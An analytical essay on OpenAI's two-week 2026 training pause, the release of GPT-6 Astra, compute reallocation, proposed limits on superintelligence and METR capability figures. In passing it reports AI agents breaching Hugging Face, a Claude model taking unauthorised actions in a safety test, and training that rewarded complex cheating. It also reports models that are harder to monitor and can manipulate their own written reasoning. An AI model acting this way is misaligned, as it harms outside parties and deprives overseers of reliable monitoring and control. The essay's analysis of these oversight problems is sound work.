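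Headlines made the halt sound larger than it was. Time's summary of *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) said the company had "paused frontier training efforts". In Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) narrowed its headline to "some aspects" of training in the first sentence. Forkast called the halt the first time a frontier lab had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns. But OpenAI had called the run "planned", which suggests it hadn't begun, and a lab gives up less by postponing a run than by halting one halfway. OpenAI later wrote that it had "restarted" the run, so it may have been under way after all.

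Customers would also hardly notice the delay. *OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) ("OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks"), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Altman addressed the timing in replies to his own announcement. He said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect releases further off. Outsiders can't easily check whether a product with no announced date has been delayed.

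Yicai relayed a more suspicious theory from social media, that a safety pause could become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. OpenAI's financial results were also disappointing. Its revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the second quarter. Pressure to grow makes an excuse more useful to a company, but it also makes a real pause more damaging. The theory does not explain the shutdown of research systems after the breach well, because the shutdown interrupted good runs along with bad ones.

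### What commentators made of it

In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Reed Albergotti (2026), Semafor's technology editor, interpreted the pause as ordinary product engineering. He conceded that it could also be seen as a sign that the models were getting scarily powerful. But he thought the breaches had shown that humanity was unlikely to be "wildly caught off guard", as it is in the science fiction that inspired the field of AI safety. He concluded that "safety is the product". In his view, OpenAI would not last long selling unreliable agents, so it had to stop and fix them.

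If he is right, the pause isn't evidence of a conversion, because a company that cares only about sales would also have paused. The argument works well for an agent that might break into a customer's network, but less well for dangers to people who aren't customers. Commercial incentives alone would give OpenAI much less reason to slow down over a model that reliably helps its buyer attack somebody else, or one that speeds up AI research and may please everyone who uses it. The breach also gives reason to doubt Albergotti's optimism about being caught off guard, since Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

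Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, and that it has no fixed length. By that definition, OpenAI was pacing in August, and whether two weeks was enough depends on what the company had to fix.

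Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. Axios lists several who had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Freedman expected the length and strength of the effort to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment from inside a company. Even without market pressure, a lab could resume too early if its tests made it overconfident.

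Others thought the pause was too small. The newsletter The Rundown AI wrote that two weeks might not have been what the employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier statement had in mind. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that it would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" for humans to stay in charge of their civilisation. He also demanded that governments immediately stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous systems (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Aguirre and Toner disagree more about whether a lab could ever make such systems safe by taking more time than about OpenAI's conduct.

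At first the pause seemed to set OpenAI apart from Anthropic. On 14 August, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios called the contrast "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two. Anthropic had once promised to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but softened that promise in February.

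The contrast lasted about two weeks, until Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Some in the industry credited the employees' statement with both companies' pauses. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether this was a "success story" for the statement, and hoped that next time the labs would act before an accident.

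Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise the statement, called the changes a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The August pause was neither predictable nor verifiable, because OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as enough evidence and when to start again, and outsiders learned of each decision from OpenAI.

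### The release of Astra

OpenAI restarted the big reinforcement learning run on 28 August, ten days after saying it was on hold. It disclosed the restart in *Path to Astra*, adding that it had first put new safety and security requirements in place and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The pause lasted at most 39 days, counting from the first shutdown on 20 July.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after judging that it might be critically dangerous. OpenAI had never given a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. The model came with protections against misuse, and OpenAI wrote that it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks taken from internal use of Codex.

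But OpenAI also said Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Some of the apparent improvement in behaviour, measured by half as many flags, may therefore reflect monitors missing more. OpenAI had other evidence that Astra was better aligned, including a new set of tests, but it had justified continuing by its confidence in safety, and monitoring, one of the main sources of that confidence, was becoming less reliable.

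Altman gave mixed signals just before the launch. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said he expected safety work to set OpenAI's pace, but he also promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". Both can be true if he expected the safety work to go quickly. He called OpenAI's leaders "pragmatic centrists", which is consistent with both statements.

### More than three days of machine work for each human day

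Three days after the launch, OpenAI published one post measuring how much AI was speeding up its research and another arguing that the industry should slow down. The Next Web observed in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that the case for a slowdown had arrived "with the numbers against it".

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At the start of June, the agents' total running time had still been less than the humans' total working time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI was counting running time, some of which produces nothing useful. An agent that runs around the clock logs three eight-hour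 workdays a day, so the ratio is roughly what OpenAI would get if every researcher kept one agent running continuously.

Other figures in the post come closer to measuring results. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. In August, the month OpenAI announced its slowdown, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since January 2025. OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and was making strong progress towards a full automated researcher by March 2028.

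OpenAI warned against reading these figures as measuring overall progress. Its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, which by itself would allow more experiments. Over half the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. As agents take over the easiest steps, the remaining ones limit how fast the whole process can go. Still, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in August than ever before, so it is hard to call it a slow month.

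In the other post, *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for slowing down (Pachocki, 2026). He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the labs had shared safety standards. He wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce those standards, turning policies like the Preparedness Framework into conditions for further development. He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This commits OpenAI to more than Altman's "we" did, though OpenAI still decides when withholding is needed.

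Pachocki's main reason was that labs were becoming less able to see what their models were thinking. OpenAI has relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki said this was working less well for three reasons: reasoning now blends with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise; models are better at manipulating their own reasoning; and they are getting much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress.

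But Pachocki thought the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. Kahn called this circular, because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. It isn't really circular, though, because it depends on what others do. If rivals and criminals will soon have dangerous models anyway, a lab that stops leaves defenders with weaker tools, but if everyone slows down, the need for new defences also grows more slowly. His argument is therefore strongest when coordination fails, which is presumably why he made international coordination his last request. He also warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

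He did not explain how OpenAI would tell the two situations apart. He wrote that the company was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because that was the only way to stay at the frontier, but in the same passage he doubted that greatly accelerating research was the right collective choice. A reader could take this as hypocrisy, but a researcher who believed the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma and had decided to keep racing while asking for rules would write the same thing.

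### Where the computing power went

The most informative evidence about the slowdown is OpenAI's own record of how it used its chips. When it shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. In the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%, but chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that the increase offset about 85% of the fall.

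The chip allocation for OpenAI's Astra-class work fell by 59.2% from its level before 7 August. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, an increase equal to 85% of the Astra-class cut. OpenAI didn't publish totals, but these percentages imply that the other models had started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra-class work, which had been using about a quarter of the total. The total therefore fell by only a little over 2%.

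The restriction seems to have worked as a security measure, since it kept a possibly dangerous model off insecure computers, but it did little to slow research that week. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and they can apply what they learn from experiments on smaller models to the next large one. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had measured what a safety restriction achieves "inside one company that wanted it to work". A lab that resented a restriction would presumably move its chips to other research even faster.

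The figures cover one week and only some kinds of training, and the earlier shutdown had already cut Astra's share. But they suggest that a rule's effect on total computing depends on what it restricts. Total computing fell after the July shutdown, which affected a service that many projects used, but the August restriction affected one class of model, and the computing moved elsewhere. OpenAI similarly wrote that discussions about pace should also consider how labs use computing power that comes under new controls.

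### Appeals to other labs

In the second week of September, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing its development, possibly alongside other labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The News International. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's safety in a race towards self-improving AI. His post drew more than a million views, and Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly agreed that a slowdown was needed.

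The timing supports the view that pressure from staff influenced Altman, but doesn't prove it, because Pachocki had just argued for voluntary slowdowns in an essay that Altman reposted and called important. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that antitrust law could still be an obstacle to an agreement between labs.

Within days, Altman told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by its chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026). In June, the company had wanted federal evaluations and transparency. Safety requirements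 could go further, since a lab that fails them might have to stop, though that would depend on how Congress wrote them.

Altman's strictest statement came on 15 September, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it could make a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intentions. This reversed the burden of proof in his July position, under which development would continue unless circumstances forced a slowdown.

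For the moment, OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the rule, so the rule was only as strict as OpenAI made it. It had restarted its big run two and a half weeks earlier, so it presumably thought it had enough evidence, even though its chief scientist doubted that any lab could safely go on at full speed for much longer. It also had stronger systems than the one it was selling. Fortune mentions an unreleased system that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. Altman said he hadn't expected that so soon.

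### Dismissals and outside assessors

If OpenAI's pace was going to depend on confidence in safety, it would depend heavily on the people who judged safety. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

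The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI objected to the way of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, even though talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The accounts are more compatible than they seem, because researchers could have broken a rule about confidential information by telling an evaluator something they thought it needed to know. Outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable or the punishment fair without seeing what the researchers shared. Whoever was right, colleagues who find a problem with a model may now hesitate before describing it to METR, and a safety case that leaves out such hesitation will look stronger than it is.

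In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, outside organisations that work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. The agreements partly answer complaints, reported by Yicai in August, that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims to have secured its systems. Assessors inside the company might see whether a paused run has stopped, or whether OpenAI has moved the run's chips to something similar.

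The assessors cannot stop a run themselves, at least under the terms OpenAI described. They can make it embarrassing for OpenAI to continue, but that depends on how much OpenAI lets them publish. Adler had asked for pacing that was predictable as well as verifiable. The assessors help with verification, but OpenAI had still not said in advance what findings would make it slow down.

### A limit on superintelligence

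On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman made the proposal that came closest to filling that gap. They suggested that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. Landymore also quotes him as writing that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so he and Brockman were not proposing to stop development.

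Pachocki suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model is given a passage that wasn't in its training data and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If the three pieces that actually come next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. For N pieces, the formula is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would presumably be a floor that no lab could go below without approval.

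A practical advantage of perplexity is that a lab can calculate it with little compute during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A regulator could therefore see a leap coming before the model learned to act as an agent. Perplexity also falls smoothly, while scores on particular tests tend to jump or reach their maximum.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because a lab could stop pretraining just above the perplexity floor and spend the rest of its computing power on reinforcement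 learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. According to OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach, reinforcement learning had rewarded complex cheating, so a limit on perplexity alone could encourage the kind of training that went wrong in July.

Kaplan also questioned the main alternative, a limit on computing power. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that recent progress had come mostly from better algorithms. A ceiling on computing power would miss such models unless governments set it low and kept lowering it. A workable limit would probably combine several measures, which would make it harder to game but also harder to negotiate.

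Anthropic also acted on 30 November, hours before Altman's post. It delayed the start of its next pretraining run by six weeks, from November to January. Landymore reports that Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and admitted that the new 14-day wait before using a frontier model to improve later ones was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for.

If a hypothetical lab finished a new model every 120 days and needed each one to begin work on the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 60-day wait by half. In practice the lab would keep working with its older models during the wait, so both increases would be smaller. Anthropic's delay to pretraining is more substantial, because pretraining comes first and delaying it also delays every later stage. But that delay lasts six weeks at one company, while OpenAI had asked for a limit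 that would apply to every lab for years.

### Actions and proposals side by side

OpenAI's conduct looks mixed. It announced its lease on the 8-gigawatt data centre in Ohio the day before it published its August statement on pacing.

| Area | What OpenAI did, August to November 2026 | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks; held back its largest run until 28 August | Slower, for weeks |
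| Use of chips | Cut Astra-class work by 59.2% in a week; other models took up most of the difference | Slower for Astra, little change overall |
| Model releases | Delayed Astra by an unknown amount, then released it on 3 September | Briefly slower |
| Automated research | Met its "research intern" goal; kept the March 2028 target for a full researcher | Faster |
| Computing investment | Leased the Ohio site, with Nvidia guaranteeing up to $105 billion | Faster, from about 2028 |
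| National policy | Called for mandatory safety requirements | Slower, if Congress passes them |
| Agreement between labs | Proposed rising limits on superintelligence | Slower, if rivals agree |
| Outside checks | Admitted four embedded assessors | None directly; a slowdown becomes easier to verify |

The measures OpenAI chose to slow itself down lasted for weeks. Those that might slow it for years need the agreement of Congress or its competitors, while the data centre and the automated researcher depend only on money and on the work succeeding. OpenAI may have acted this way because it believed what it said about coordination, or because waiting for coordination was convenient. The evidence in the table fits both explanations, but if OpenAI refused a limit that its rivals had accepted, that would support the second.

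### What METR's figures can and cannot show

AI as a whole did not visibly slow down. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

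These figures can't show what would have happened without a pause. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, two weeks of progress multiply the horizon by 2^(14/110), or about 1.09. If the two-week pause delayed every model METR tested by two weeks, the best models would have reached about 29.5 hours without it, instead of 27. A difference that small could easily go undetected, because the measure depends on which tasks the testers choose and how long people take to do them. Even a 39-day delay to every model would change the result by a factor of only about 1.28.

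The real effect on METR's figures was probably smaller still. METR tests models from several companies, and a rival's release can set the record while OpenAI waits. Some of the models may have finished training before July. The run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so any effect might appear only in 2027. The best comparison would be with a similar lab that hadn't paused, but the most similar lab, Anthropic, paused at about the same time.

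METR's other November calculation seems more relevant because it uses OpenAI's own data, but it covers pretraining, and the August pause was in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. OpenAI had published a record of how well its base models, meaning models after pretraining only, predict its internal code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slower decline. The error could have fallen just as fast whether OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks or for six months.

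The acceleration also doesn't show that the pause did nothing. Progress can be fast and still slower than it would otherwise have been, which is how Dean Ball had described pacing in July. But the figures do show that if OpenAI's measures slowed progress at all, other forces were much stronger.

### How later coverage remembered July

Journalists who looked back on the summer mostly wrote about the breach and rarely mentioned Altman's podcast remark of 28 July. Forkast, an exception, opened its August article with the remark and wrote that three weeks later the company "did something more concrete than pace". That makes the remark sound like an announcement of the pause, but Altman had said in the same interview that OpenAI had already paused training.

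Nolan wrote in early September that the pauses marked a shift for an industry that had spent years in a race. ThePrint, summarising Altman's interview with Time, wrote that some of OpenAI's biggest ambitions were "in pause mode", but it also noted that Astra had already met the goal of automating an entry-level researcher's work.

The press continued to treat Altman's change of tone as news. On 11 September, six weeks after the podcast, The News International asked in its headline why he was "suddenly" talking about slowing down. On 1 December, Landymore compared Altman's fear that AI was moving too fast to a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion, and joked about wishing someone could do something about it. Landymore also dated OpenAI's training pause to September, but the company had restarted its largest run by then. Readers who were surprised by Altman's caution in July, September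 and December might have thought he had changed his mind three times.

Altman gave two accounts of how much the breach mattered. In early September, he told Axios that people shouldn't project "all sorts of things" onto one incident, and that the reason for care was rapid progress in general. Less than two weeks later, he told Fortune that the breach was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.
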